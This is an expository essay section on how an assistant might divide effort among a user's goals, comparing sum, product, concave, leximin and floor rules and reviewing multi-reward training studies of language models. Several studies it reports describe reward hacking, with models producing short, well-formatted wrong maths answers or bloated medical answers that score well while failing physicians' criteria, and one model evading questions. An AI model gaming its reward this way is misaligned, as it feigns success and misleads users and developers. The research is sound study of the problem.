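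Single-minded achievement is the hard case. Srinivasa Ramanujan lost a college scholarship because he neglected every subject except mathematics, and few people who know his theorems wish he had spread his effort more evenly. Suppose one life scores 9 in its main pursuit and 1 in everything else, and another scores 4 in each. The specialist has the higher sum, 10 to 8, and the all-rounder has the higher product, 16 to 9. The two lives tie at ε = 0.5, because $\sqrt{9}+\sqrt{1}$ equals $\sqrt{4}+\sqrt{4}$. Someone who thinks the specialist's life is better can still give some weight to balance, but only with ε below 0.5. That rules out the product, which would also rate a life with nothing in one category as worthless.

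Darwin's own remedy, if he could live again, was to make a rule of reading some poetry and hearing some music at least once a week. This would have taken very little time from his research, and it fits with Hurka's conclusion that most people do best with moderate specialisation.

Both cases concern whole lives, but an assistant usually plans a morning. A user can lead a balanced life while giving each morning to a single goal, such as Monday to the job and Tuesday to the flat. If the assistant multiplies the results within each session, Monday scores zero because the flat got no attention, even though the week is balanced. A concave rule should therefore apply to the results over whatever period the user cares about, including what the user does without the assistant.

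### Counting the same thing twice

Critics of concave rules object that the values already include diminishing returns, so applying a concave function discounts them a second time, as Greene and Baron's subjects did. In the running example, the product rule gives up 1.92 units of value and gains nothing that counts in the user's own valuation.

A defender of concave aggregation can reply that the extra weight reflects how benefits are spread across the goals, not the value of any single goal. The user may value having all three goals served, beyond what each is worth separately. If so, the assistant should be able to find this out by asking whether the user would rather have one more unit of benefit on a goal at 1 or on a goal at 4. A user who understands the question and chooses the goal at 1 has a preference that is not included in the sum.

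It is hard to know whether two benefits are really equal. John Broome raised this problem for the Priority View in *Weighing Goods* (1991), asking what it means to call two benefits the same size if one counts for more. When a user prefers a gain on the worse-served goal to a seemingly equal gain on another, the user may be giving that goal extra weight, or the assistant may have underestimated the gain. Both explanations lead to the same decision now, so the assistant can often leave the question open, as long as it doesn't both raise its estimate of the gain and give the goal extra weight.

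Uncertainty about the weights is a reason to make them less extreme, but the product goes further than that uncertainty justifies. Suppose the assistant might have the job search and the holiday the wrong way round, so that the true weights are 1, 3 and 6. The 3, 1, 0 split would then be worth only 3.47, while equal shares would still be worth 8.47. If the assistant is less than 72% sure that it has the order right, equal shares beat the original split. But it can do better without a concave rule by averaging the weights. At 72% these become 4.6, 3 and 2.4, and maximizing the sum then gives the three goals about 2 hours 13 minutes, 1 hour 6 minutes and 41 minutes. The expected value is 8.85, compared with 8.47 for equal shares.

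### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a few assumptions about gambles lead to a weighted sum. The theorem concerns individuals and society, but the mathematics is the same for goals and a user. It has these premises:

- For each goal, gambles rank by the expected value of some measure $v_i$.
- For the user overall, gambles rank by the expected value of some measure W.
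- If two gambles have the same expected value on every goal, they are equally good overall.

The third premise means that only the goals' expected values matter, so W can be written as a function of them. Now take a gamble that gives outcome x with probability p and outcome y otherwise. Its expected values are $p\,v(x) + (1-p)\,v(y)$, where v stands for the list of values on all the goals. By the second premise, its overall worth is the same mixture of the worth of x and the worth of y:

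$W(p\,v(x)+(1-p)\,v(y)) = p\,W(v(x)) + (1-p)\,W(v(y))$

A function that satisfies this for every mixture must have the form $\sum_i w_i v_i$ plus a constant, so it has no curvature. If doing better on one goal without doing worse on any other is always an improvement, all the weights are positive.

Results of this kind influence AI research. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on learning from people with different preferences, says that widely accepted axioms justify adding up users' utilities, and gives this as a reason to train models on a reward that adds them up.

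The theorem leaves more room for balance than it first appears to. It doesn't fix the weights, and it allows value to be a nonlinear function of hours. It also assumes that $v_i$ is the measure that describes the user's attitude to gambles on that goal. Someone who favours the product can say that this measure is the logarithm of what the assistant has been calling value, in which case the sum of logarithms satisfies every premise.

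That reply implies that, even when no other goal is involved, a user would be indifferent between a flat worth 4 for certain and an even chance of a flat worth 2 or one worth 8. The assistant could ask the user about such a gamble. If the user prefers the gamble, which averages 5, the logarithm is wrong for flats, and the case for using it has to rest on something other than the user's attitude to risk.

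### Expected results and actual results

A defender who keeps the original measure of value has to reject one of the premises. Which one depends on whether the defender applies the rule before or after the uncertainty is resolved, as a coin toss illustrates.

Suppose a user wants two equally important research reports, and the assistant has four hours to work on them. Each hour of work on a report adds 1 to its value.

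| Plan | Sum | Product of expected results | Expected product of actual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours on one report | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin, then four hours on the winner | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Two hours on each report | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three plans score the same under the sum. If the assistant judges expected results, the coin toss is as good as the even split, since each report gets two hours on average. If it judges actual results, the coin toss is as bad as choosing one report outright, because one report will get no time.

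Peter Diamond used a case like this against Harsanyi in 1967. If only one of two people can get a benefit, giving each an even chance seems fairer than picking one, yet Harsanyi's premises make the two procedures equally good. Diamond rejected the second premise, that society should rank gambles by expected value. His argument is much weaker when applied to goals, because a report, unlike a person, has no stake in getting a chance.

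Scott Garrabrant's 2022 posts on geometric rationality defend a more general version of Diamond's position. They recommend calculating each party's expected value and then taking the geometric mean across parties, which amounts to a weighted product. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, Garrabrant accepts that this violates one of the standard von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms of expected utility, since a mixture of two options can be better than either. On his view, the axiom is wrong, because tossing a coin can be a reasonable compromise between parties who want different things.

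The usual objection is that such an agent can't keep to its plan. Once the coin has landed, following the result gives a product of zero and tossing again gives 4, so an assistant that reapplied the rule would keep tossing. Garrabrant's supporters can reply that the agent should treat the first toss as binding, as two people would if they had agreed to it. But an assistant with one user has no agreement to honour, and it doesn't need the coin if it can divide the hours between the goals.

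Judging actual results avoids the endless tossing but breaks Harsanyi's third premise. Suppose the choice is between a certain 4 on each report and a gamble that gives 9 on one and 1 on the other, with each report equally likely to get the 9. The gamble is better for each report in expectation, at 5 instead of 4. But the product of actual results is 9 under the gamble and 16 with certainty, so the rule favors the certain option.

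For a single user, this seems the better violation to accept. The user is left with whichever reports exist when the day ends, and if they wanted balance, having had an even chance of getting a second report doesn't provide it. The two approaches also tend to give similar results over many sessions. If the assistant tosses a coin for each of ten sessions, the chance that one report gets all ten is about 0.2%.

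### Training language models on several rewards

Developers face the same choice of rule when they train a language model by reinforcement learning on several rewards, such as one score for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Most use a weighted sum. Experiments with other rules are the best available evidence on how concave aggregation works in practice, although the goals in them are properties of a response rather than activities that compete for a person's time.

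#### The Inada Reward Transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, replaced the raw reward r with a transformed one:

$\mathrm{IRT}(r) = U(r-\tau+1)$ if $r > \tau$, and $\beta(r-\tau)$ if $r \le \tau$

Here τ is the threshold for a satisfactory score, and β sets how steep the penalty is below it. Above the threshold, U is the concave curve from the Atkinson family, $(C^{1-\gamma}-1)/(1-\gamma)$, with γ in place of ε. The name comes from the Inada conditions in economics, under which the first unit of a good is extremely valuable and each further unit adds less.

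A response that scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness has the same plain sum, 2, as one that scores 1 for each. Transforming only the harmlessness score, with β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0, changes the totals to 0 for the first response and 1.69 for the second.

The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on these rewards and used a larger Gemma model to compare its responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. They transformed only the harmlessness reward, and chose β, γ and τ by trying a few values on separate data. Excluding ties, the model trained with the transformed reward won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so it won about 34% of the total and lost 11%.

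They then removed each part of the transformation in turn.

| Version | Harmlessness wins (ties) | Helpfulness wins (ties) |
|---|---|---|
| Full transformation | 75% (55%) | 52% (19%) |
| No steep penalty for low scores (β = 1) | 88% (82%) | 7% (45%) |
| No flattening of high scores (γ = 0) | 65% (52%) | 60% (16%) |

The steep penalty mattered more than the flattening. Without the flattening, the model became somewhat less harmless and more helpful. Without the steep penalty, its helpfulness collapsed, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues attribute to the model evading questions. The 88% in that row is a share of only the 18% of comparisons that weren't ties.

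The collapse is hard to reconcile with the theory, because a weaker penalty for harm should give a model less reason to evade questions, but here it coincided with far more evasion. This suggests that something in the training run besides the shape of the reward affected the result. Since helpfulness kept its original reward, the experiment is better evidence for protecting one critical goal than for balancing several.

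#### When a sum rewards the easy goals

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what goes wrong with a plain sum. The team trained models on mathematics with equal weights on correct answers, correct format and suitable length. Format and length were easy to learn, and in one run the model learned to write short, well-formatted answers that were wrong. Between steps 35 and 40 of that run, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%.

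Their remedy, AMRP, keeps changing the weights during training. It gives more weight to a reward that lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving. The comparison included a simpler method that only gives more weight to low scores, which is the nearest thing to concave aggregation. These are averages over three mathematics benchmarks for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, on a scale of 0 to 100:

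| Training | Accuracy | Mean of accuracy, format and length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 75.4 |
| More weight on low scores | 43.5 | 79.2 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 66.8 |

Giving extra weight to low scores recovered only part of the accuracy lost in training. When Yuan and colleagues removed AMRP's signal for lagging rewards, accuracy fell by less than four points, so most of the gain came from elsewhere.

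The last column shows that AMRP did worse than equal weights on the equal-weight average, which the training was meant to raise. Its answers are still better, because correctness matters more than format and equal weights treat them as equally important. But correcting the weights wasn't enough by itself. Fixing the weight on accuracy at twice each of the others gave 45.9, and combining those same weights with AMRP gave 60.2.

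Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce each reward's weight as the reward nears its maximum. They multiply the weight by $(1-s)^{\gamma}$, where s is the share of the possible reward that the model already earns. With γ = 1, this factor is the slope of a squared-distance penalty like Pihlakas's, with the set point at the maximum. On mathematics, correctness was higher than under a fixed-weight method in 12 of 15 comparisons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not be able to close the remaining gap to the maximum, so a reward that can't improve will keep its full weight, much as hopeless goals do under the squared penalty.

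The same curve can arise without any concern for balance. *DecompRL* (2026), on training models to write code, shows that a concave function of the success rate shifts training effort towards harder problems. If a programmer needs only one working solution from k attempts, a small rise in the success rate p raises the chance of getting one by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much, which is Wang's discount up to a constant. With four attempts, a small improvement raises that chance 729 times as much on a problem the model solves 10% of the time as on one it solves 90% of the time. The extra weight on the harder problem follows from what the programmer needs, so it doesn't have to be defended as a principle.

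#### Criteria that must hold together

When a medical answer's score is a sum, trivial advice can make up for a missed emergency. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a weighted sum of rubric criteria. The model's score on criteria of the same kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

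The researchers then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, so that a group earned credit only if all of its criteria held. This recovered about a third of the loss. Within a group the score is a product of ones and zeros, so meeting one criterion raises the expected score in proportion to the chance that the others hold. Their full method adds conditions that cancel a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the others. Both scores are better than the sum's, but the score on the physicians' criteria is still well below the model's score before training.

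This is only partial evidence for concave aggregation. Advice to drink fluids is worth little to a patient who should have called an ambulance, so the criteria are complements, like left and right shoes, and adding them up was the wrong way to describe their value. Goals such as a job search and a holiday are not related in this way.

Changing the aggregation rule doesn't always help. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed, varied only the weights and hierarchy used to combine them, and found no consistent improvement in evaluation. *MatrixReward* (2026) found that scoring responses by their distance from the best and worst results in the group gave an average of 63.0 on four benchmarks, against 59.8 for a weighted sum. The negative result comes from grading finished responses, where no model is learning to exploit the rule. In training, a model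 has thousands of steps to learn what the sum over-rewards, so a flaw that hardly affects a ranking can ruin the model.

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, adjust for how strongly each reward pulls on the model, regardless of its current score. When two rewards pull in compatible directions but one pulls nine times as hard, their method moves the ratio part of the way from nine towards its square root, three. Helpfulness averaged 5.59, compared with 5.17 for the best competing method, and harmlessness averaged 6.90, compared with 6.46. Both could improve because training on the sum of the rewards had left room to raise one without lowering the other. Where rewards conflict, the method treats helpfulness and harmlessness as equals, but correctness in mathematics takes priority over brevity. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large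 Language Models*, use the most extreme form of concave aggregation, favouring the worst-served objective while the model is writing.

An assistant that grades its own work on a user's goals can go wrong in the same way the mathematics models did. If it scores the flat search by counting suitable flats, it can find sixty and raise its total score while the job search stalls. A concave rule limits how much the extra flats can add to the total, which is useful if the assistant doesn't know how many the user will view.

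## Floors and leximin: guaranteeing something to every goal

A user who adds "and whatever happens, don't drop the flat search" is asking for a guarantee. Leximin and floors can give one, in different ways. Most concave rules can't, because a large enough gain on one goal can still make up for a loss on another.

### How the rules rank outcomes

Maximin picks the outcome whose lowest value is highest. Only that lowest value counts, so two plans that leave the holiday equally badly off tie, even if one does far more for the job search. Leximin breaks such ties by sorting each outcome's values from lowest to highest and picking the outcome with the higher value at the first place where the sorted lists differ.

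Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, give an example of three options with values (5, 2, 4), (2, 6, 3) and (8, 7, 1). Sorted from lowest to highest, these become (2, 4, 5), (2, 3, 6) and (1, 7, 8). Maximin rules out (8, 7, 1) and ties the other two. Leximin picks (5, 2, 4) because its second-lowest value is 4, compared with 3 for (2, 6, 3). Maximizing either the sum or the product would pick (8, 7, 1), which leximin ranks last.

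A floor sets a minimum for each goal, either on effort ($h_i \ge f_i$) or on results ($v_i \ge m_i$). The assistant picks the plan with the highest total value among those that meet every floor.

#### Computing a leximin allocation

Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023), in *Leximin Approximation*, describe a procedure that researchers have proposed independently many times:

1. Find the highest value that all the goals can reach together.
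2. Check whether each goal could go higher while the others stay at or above that value. If it couldn't, fix it where it is.
3. Raise the remaining goals together as far as they can go, fix the ones that get stuck, and repeat until every goal is fixed.

Suppose that in the running example, holiday planning adds nothing after the first hour, so its value stops at 0.69. All three goals can reach 0.69 if the assistant spends 7 minutes on the job search, 16 minutes on the flat search and an hour on the holiday. The holiday can't go higher, so the assistant leaves it there and raises the other two together until the four hours run out. Each of those two then has a value of 3.50, with 47 minutes spent on the job search in total and 2 hours 13 minutes on the flat search.

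The procedure needs accurate numbers. If two goals share one unit of value, each should get 0.5. But a program that calculates 0.49 will find that either goal could still reach 0.51, so it fixes neither goal's value and may never stop. An assistant with only rough estimates can instead give the next few minutes to the worst-served goal that can still improve.

#### Another meaning of "leximin"

Some AI papers use "leximin" for a different rule. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, apply the word to a method that optimises objectives one after another in a fixed order of priority. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) call this kind of ordering lexicographic in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

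Under leximin, priority depends on how well each goal is doing, so it can shift from one goal to another as the work goes on. A fixed order of priority can give nearly the opposite result. If the job search comes first in a fixed order, it gets all four hours, whereas leximin gives it sixteen minutes. This is because the fixed order ranks even a tiny gain on the job search above anything the assistant could do for the flat search.

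### The four-hour example

Leximin on value brings all three goals to the same value v. Reaching v takes $e^{v/a}-1$ hours on a goal with weight a, and the hours must add up to four, so

$e^{v/6} + e^{v/3} + e^{v} = 7$

The solution is v = 1.42, with 0.27 hours on the job search, 0.60 on the flat search and 3.13 on the holiday. This is the equal-value division again, and its total of 4.25 is about two fifths of the best possible.

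Leximin can also compare progress, before asking how much that progress matters. It then gives the same equal split as the product rule.

With a floor of half an hour for each goal, the holiday gets only its half hour, and the assistant divides the remaining 3.5 hours between the job and the flat by the rule of equal marginal value. The resulting total is 3.6% below the best possible.

| Rule | Job | Flat | Holiday | Total value | Value of the worst-served goal |
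|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 h | 1 h | 0 | 10.40 | 0 |
| Half-hour floor, then sum | 2 h 40 min | 50 min | 30 min | 10.02 | 0.41 |
| Product | 1 h 20 min | 1 h 20 min | 1 h 20 min | 8.47 | 0.85 |
| Leximin on progress | 1 h 20 min | 1 h 20 min | 1 h 20 min | 8.47 | 0.85 |
| Leximin on value | 16 min | 36 min | 3 h 8 min | 4.25 | 1.42 |

Each step down the table protects the holiday more but lowers the total by a larger amount. The floor raises the holiday's value by 0.41 and lowers the total by 0.38. Moving from the floor to an equal split adds another 0.44 to the holiday and takes another 1.55 from the total. Moving from an equal split to leximin adds another 0.57 and takes another 4.22.

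The loss from a floor also grows faster than the floor itself. A floor of fifteen minutes per goal lowers the total by 0.16, half an hour lowers it by 0.38, and a full hour lowers it by 1.03. The loss is smaller when the assistant has more time. The half-hour floor takes 14% off the best total when the assistant has two hours, but less than 0.1% when it has ten, since the best ten-hour plan already gives the holiday eighteen minutes. An assistant with plenty of time can therefore guarantee small floors with almost no loss.

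### Testing the argument for leximin

Leximin comes from the theory of justice. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities in a society's basic institutions are just only if they benefit the worst off, and Amartya Sen had proposed the leximin version of this idea a year earlier in a book on collective choice. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond showed that a consistent ranking of outcomes has to be leximin if it meets these conditions, which I restate for goals instead of people:

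- **No waste.** If one goal does better and none does worse, the outcome is better.
- **Swapping.** Exchanging the values of two goals makes the outcome neither better nor worse.
- **Equity.** Suppose two outcomes differ on only two goals, and the same goal is the worse served of the two in both. The outcome that is better for that goal is better overall, however much the other goal loses.

The no-waste condition is hard to reject for goals or for people.

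Swapping is more doubtful. Among people, it expresses the idea that nobody counts for more than anybody else, but among goals it is reasonable only if the values already include how much each goal matters. A minor goal then looks badly served just because it is minor. Under leximin on value, the holiday reaches 88% of the value it would have if it got all four hours, while the job search reaches 15%. Few users would call the holiday the neglected goal in that plan. Comparing progress avoids this result, but only by ignoring importance.

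Leximin's priority for the lowest goal comes mostly from the equity condition. This condition implies that values of 1.1 and 1.2 are better than values of 1 and 100, because the lower goal gains 0.1. Rawls justifies such a strong priority between people on the ground that one person's gain doesn't make up for another person's loss. But he also accepted that a person may balance their own losses against their own gains, as in the one-child case with Albert, so the usual argument for the equity condition doesn't apply within one life.

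#### Dependants, later selves and goals the user won't trade

A defender of leximin can reply that one user's goals often affect several people. The flat may be for the user's mother, who has to leave her own by the end of the month. A better job for the user won't give her somewhere to live, so the reasons for protecting the worst off fully apply. But those reasons apply to people rather than goals. If the user has five goals and the mother has one, the assistant should compare how the two people fare, counting any of the user's new salary that goes towards her rent.

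Another reply treats a person's later selves as something like other people. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) argues that a person's connection to their distant future is a matter of degree. If so, the goal of sorting out a pension might deserve some protection from a user who cares mostly about this year. But Parfit saw that while the argument may extend principles of distribution to the stages of one life, it may also give those principles less weight, since the boundaries between people matter less too. And unlike a stranger, the user at seventy will probably still benefit from a better job today.

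There are some goals the user won't trade for progress on others. No number of good vacancies makes up for failing to renew a prescription. This is a good reason for a guarantee, but it supports a floor better than leximin. Once the assistant has renewed the prescription, the user wants nothing more from that goal, but leximin would keep giving it time as long as it had the lowest value and could still improve.

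### The goal that absorbs everything

Leximin will give up any amount on the other goals for a small gain to the worst-served one. Hartman and colleagues use the values (1, 2, 3) and (0.9, 1000, 1000) to show how much a small concession on the lowest value can raise the others. Leximin still prefers (1, 2, 3) because its lowest value is higher.

The running example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the holiday matters a tenth as much as before, with a weight of 0.1. Leximin on value then gives it 3 hours 55 minutes and leaves five minutes for the job and the flat together, for a total value of 0.48. But if the weight is exactly zero, no amount of work can improve the holiday's value, so the procedure fixes it at zero in the first round. The job search then gets one hour and the flat search gets three, for a total of 8.32. An assistant can't estimate a weight precisely enough to tell these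 cases apart, yet its whole plan depends on the difference. Abernethy and colleagues note that other researchers have criticised leximin as a standard of fairness because small changes can make it unstable.

If leximin compares goals by progress, the slowest goal can still take most of the time. If progress on the flat search were ten times slower than on the other goals, leximin would give the search 3 hours 40 minutes and each of the others ten minutes.

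### Floors on effort and floors on results

A floor on effort can't use up the budget this way, because the assistant knows in advance the most effort it can require. The user can also check it easily. But half an hour of work may produce nothing useful, especially on a goal that has value only when finished.

A floor on results is closer to what most users want, but it is harder to predict how much the other goals will lose. If one workable itinerary takes half an hour, the combined value of the job and flat searches falls by 0.78 from 10.40. If it takes two hours, the value falls by 3.65. The assistant can limit this risk by combining a floor on results with a cap on effort, such as "one workable itinerary, but stop and tell me if it takes more than an hour".

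Researchers who train language models mostly set floors on results. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), for example, formulates training as maximising a weighted sum of some objectives while requiring others to meet minimum thresholds.

A user may not know what minimum to ask for. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) contrasts an absolute threshold, such as arriving within 30 minutes, with slack, such as arriving at most 20% later than the fastest possible time. An assistant can apply slack to the total. If the user would give up 5% of the best total to help the worst-served goal, the holiday can have 38 minutes. Users can probably answer "How much of the rest would you give up for this?" more easily than "How many minutes should this get?", and some plan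 will always satisfy their answer.

### When the floors don't all fit

Three half-hour floors need an hour and a half. If the assistant has only one hour, it could shrink each floor to twenty minutes, for a total value of 2.88, or drop the holiday floor and keep the other two, for 3.65. Shrinking is sometimes fair when the floors guarantee effort, but it makes no sense when they guarantee results if a third of an itinerary is useless.

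When goals have a fixed order of importance, Tercan and Prabhu start with the most important goal's floor and add the others one at a time, in order, until the assistant can't meet them all together. Any remaining effort goes to the next goal on the list, even if its floor is out of reach. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives a selection rule with a similar effect. The agent discards every action that falls below the threshold for the most important goal. If no action reaches that threshold, the agent keeps only those that come closest.

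This can be a bad way to treat an impossible request. Suppose the user ranks a shortlist of flats first, two job applications second and an itinerary third, and these take six hours, two hours and one hour. With four hours, the assistant would spend all four on the shortlist and finish nothing. If it skipped the shortlist, it could finish everything else with an hour to spare. An older method by Uchibe and Doya, which drops the most badly violated constraints until the rest are compatible, might help here. Tercan and Prabhu object that it ignores the order of importance, and part of a shortlist might matter more to the user than the applications and the itinerary together. The assistant can see the conflict before it starts, so it should ask the user which they would prefer.

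### How long a floor should last

A plan can be right every week and still neglect a goal for a year. Suppose the user gives the assistant four hours each week, and new vacancies and flats keep both searches as valuable as before. The best weekly split is always three hours for one search, one hour for the other and none for the holiday.

A scheduler that always runs the most important program can leave a minor one waiting forever if more important programs keep arriving. Computer scientists call this starvation. According to a rumour in operating-systems textbooks, when MIT shut down an IBM 7094 in 1973, staff found a low-priority job submitted in 1967 that had never run. The standard remedy is ageing, which raises a program's priority the longer it waits.

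Ageing needs some adjustment before it suits an assistant. If the assistant adds 0.1 to the holiday's weight for every week without work on it, the weight passes 1.5, the shadow price of an hour, in the sixth week, but the holiday then gets only three minutes. It would be more useful to give the holiday, after a long wait, a block of time long enough to get something done.

A longer period also lets the assistant choose when to do the work. Suppose the floor is two hours every four weeks and progress on the holiday carries over. The other goals lose 3.13 in total with half an hour of work each week and 3.65 with a single two-hour block, so spreading the work out is better. But if each return to the holiday takes ten minutes of catching up, the single block is better, with a loss of 4.03 compared with 4.24 for the weekly plan.

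The assistant has to keep a record for any floor that lasts longer than one session. Thresholded learning methods have had trouble with this. Tercan and Prabhu cite earlier work showing that one does badly when rewards arrive along the way, because it can't account for what it has already received. The period also has to end before the result stops being useful. For example, meeting a monthly floor on 31 August doesn't help with a holiday earlier that month.

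### Thresholded priority and soft maximin

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas looked for a compromise between maximin and the plain sum that didn't need thresholds. They presented it at a workshop in 2021 and published a longer study in 2023. Their main function, SFELLA, transforms the score x on each objective before adding the results:

$f(x) = \ln(x+1)$ if $x > 0$, and $1-e^{-x}$ otherwise

Compared with a small gain on an objective at zero, the same gain counts about twenty times as much at −3 and a quarter as much at +3. This is a soft maximin rule, because it gives the worst objective strong priority but still counts the others.

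SFELLA was compared with a thresholded priority rule, which first brings safety up to a set level and then maximises performance. Both controlled simple learning agents in small grid worlds. In BreakableBottles, an agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop one on the way if it holds two. The thresholded agent sometimes stalled during training because every way of finishing the task carried too much risk of a breakage. SFELLA gave finishing some weight from the start and learned faster. By the end of training, the two performed equally well in three of the four worlds.

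SFELLA did poorly in the remaining world, where the agent has to push a box out of its way. When the researchers rescaled the safety scores, SFELLA did better than the thresholded rule in 5 of 16 tests and worse in 2. So the experiments suggest that soft maximin learns faster when nobody knows the right threshold, but they don't show that it reaches better plans.

In another world, the agents had to collect food, water and gold. An earlier function, $-e^{-x}$, barely rewards gains on an objective that is already doing well. When gold was most valuable, the agent using that function spent 40 of the last 5,000 steps on gold, while SFELLA spent 258. SFELLA collected far more gold and slightly less food and water. It also spent 1,620 steps crossing the empty tile between resources, compared with 1,855 for the other agent, partly because it allowed a temporary imbalance.

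Abernethy and colleagues later clarified how exponential functions relate to leximin. They proved that minimising $\sum_i e^{-c v_i}$ leads to the leximin outcome as c grows, unless the set of possible outcomes is unstable in a particular sense. These are the results for the running example:

| c | Job | Flat | Holiday | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 h 19 min | 1 h 34 min | 7 min | 10.13 |
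| 1 | 46 min | 1 h 16 min | 1 h 58 min | 6.95 |
| 10 | 19 min | 42 min | 2 h 59 min | 4.63 |

Multiplying c by ten has the same effect as multiplying all three weights by ten. Scaling the weights this way would change nothing under the plain sum, but here it can change the holiday's time from seven minutes to almost two hours. An assistant that uses an exponential rule therefore has to choose its units carefully.

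Smith and colleagues also suggested that an agent should ask a person when the soft rule blocks an action that the plain sum would select and the agent has no other usable plan. An assistant could ask about the holiday on similar grounds, since the sum gives the holiday no time and leximin gives it three hours.

#### Priority rules in language models

Recent work has taken priority rules from grid worlds to language models, mostly with a fixed order. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly and, as a secondary aim, briefly. Training encourages a response if its score, measured relative to other responses, is positive. Under a sum, a response at −0.5 for correctness and +2 for brevity gets +1.5, so the model learns to give more short, wrong answers. When the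 two scores conflict, their method replaces the sum with

$A_1\left[1-\tanh\left(\alpha|A_2|/|A_1|\right)\right]$

where $A_1$ is the score for correctness, $A_2$ the score for brevity and α the weight on brevity. The factor in brackets is always positive, so brevity can weaken the verdict on correctness but never reverse it. The model solved 59.9% of problems on average, compared with 51.0% under a sum and 50.9% under a method with a hard cutoff. It also kept more of its answers within the length limit than either.

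In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) started with separate specialist models for reasoning correctness, verification, efficiency and conciseness. They checked each answer from a student model against the objectives in order, and the specialist for the first unmet objective corrected the answer. The student kept about 90% of the specialists' gains in accuracy and correct reasoning, compared with about 57% for the next best method. *CONCUR* (2026) instead applies a priority order to every pair of responses in a group.

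These methods protect a goal that the developer has already named as most important. They are good evidence that an assistant should protect the goal its user has said comes first, but they don't support helping whichever goal is worst served.

Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (*MINT*, 2026) tested something closer to maximin. For each turn in a conversation, they generated eight replies and scored them for practical help and emotional warmth. They then trained the model to prefer the reply whose lower score was highest. On emotional-support conversations, the average lower score rose from 0.37 to 0.64, and both scores improved. They compared the result with the model before this training, not with one trained on the replies with the highest sum, so some of the gain may come from choosing the best of eight. They also used the same judge model to choose the training examples and grade the results.

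The benefit depended on how unbalanced the original model was. In price negotiations, where the original model was already fairly balanced, the trained model had a clear advantage in its opening message but none by the eighth turn.

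## How current AI agents divide their effort

An agent can divide its budget badly by dropping a goal that was worth some effort, or by starting on every goal and finishing too little. Dropping a goal or spreading effort can also be the right choice, so a tester needs to know what the same agent could have achieved by dividing the same budget differently.

### Six problems under one budget

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since replaced. It has 50 contests each in olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning puzzles. Each contest has three easy problems, two medium ones and a hard one, in random order and without difficulty labels. Each model first worked through the contests without a limit, to measure how much it would naturally use. It then had 20% or 80%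 of that amount to share among the six problems. The limit applied to output tokens when the model had no tools, and to actions such as running a program when it did. Reasoning and writing files didn't count as actions.

To find the reference allocation, the researchers ran the same model on each problem separately, five times at each of five budget levels. They then checked all 46,656 ways of assigning one of these levels, or nothing, to each of the six problems, and chose the plan within the total budget that had the highest expected number of correct answers. This is a version of the knapsack problem in which each item comes in several sizes.

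These are the average numbers of correct answers out of six, across all models and domains:

| Setting | Budget | Model's own division | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 20% | 1.72 | 2.93 |
| Without tools | 80% | 2.97 | 4.07 |
| With tools | 20% | 3.09 | 4.14 |
| With tools | 80% | 3.98 | 5.04 |

The gap is a little over one problem in every row. The reference did better in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, setting, budget and domain. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8 in mathematics with tools, where the smaller budget was a single action, which left almost nothing to divide. A larger budget didn't always help. Hy-3, a model from Tencent, solved fewer mathematics problems and puzzles with seven or eight actions than with two.

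Part of the gap comes from the method. The reference score uses the best success rates, selected after the fact, and each rate comes from only five runs. If a model solved a problem 60% of the time at every budget level, the best of its five observed rates would average about 84%. On the other hand, the reference score counts the full budget level for each problem, even when the solo run used less. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the gap as a diagnosis and don't promise that a model could reach the reference score in a real contest.

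At the 80% budget without tools, equal division also beat some models' own choices. Wang and colleagues report this for three of the six models in their abstract but name four in their results. Their comparison favors equal division because it counts a problem as solved if any of 25 solo runs succeeded within a sixth of the budget. At the 20% budget, equal shares could be too small to use. GPT-5.5, with its reasoning mode off, had 36 tokens for six abstract puzzles, or six tokens each.

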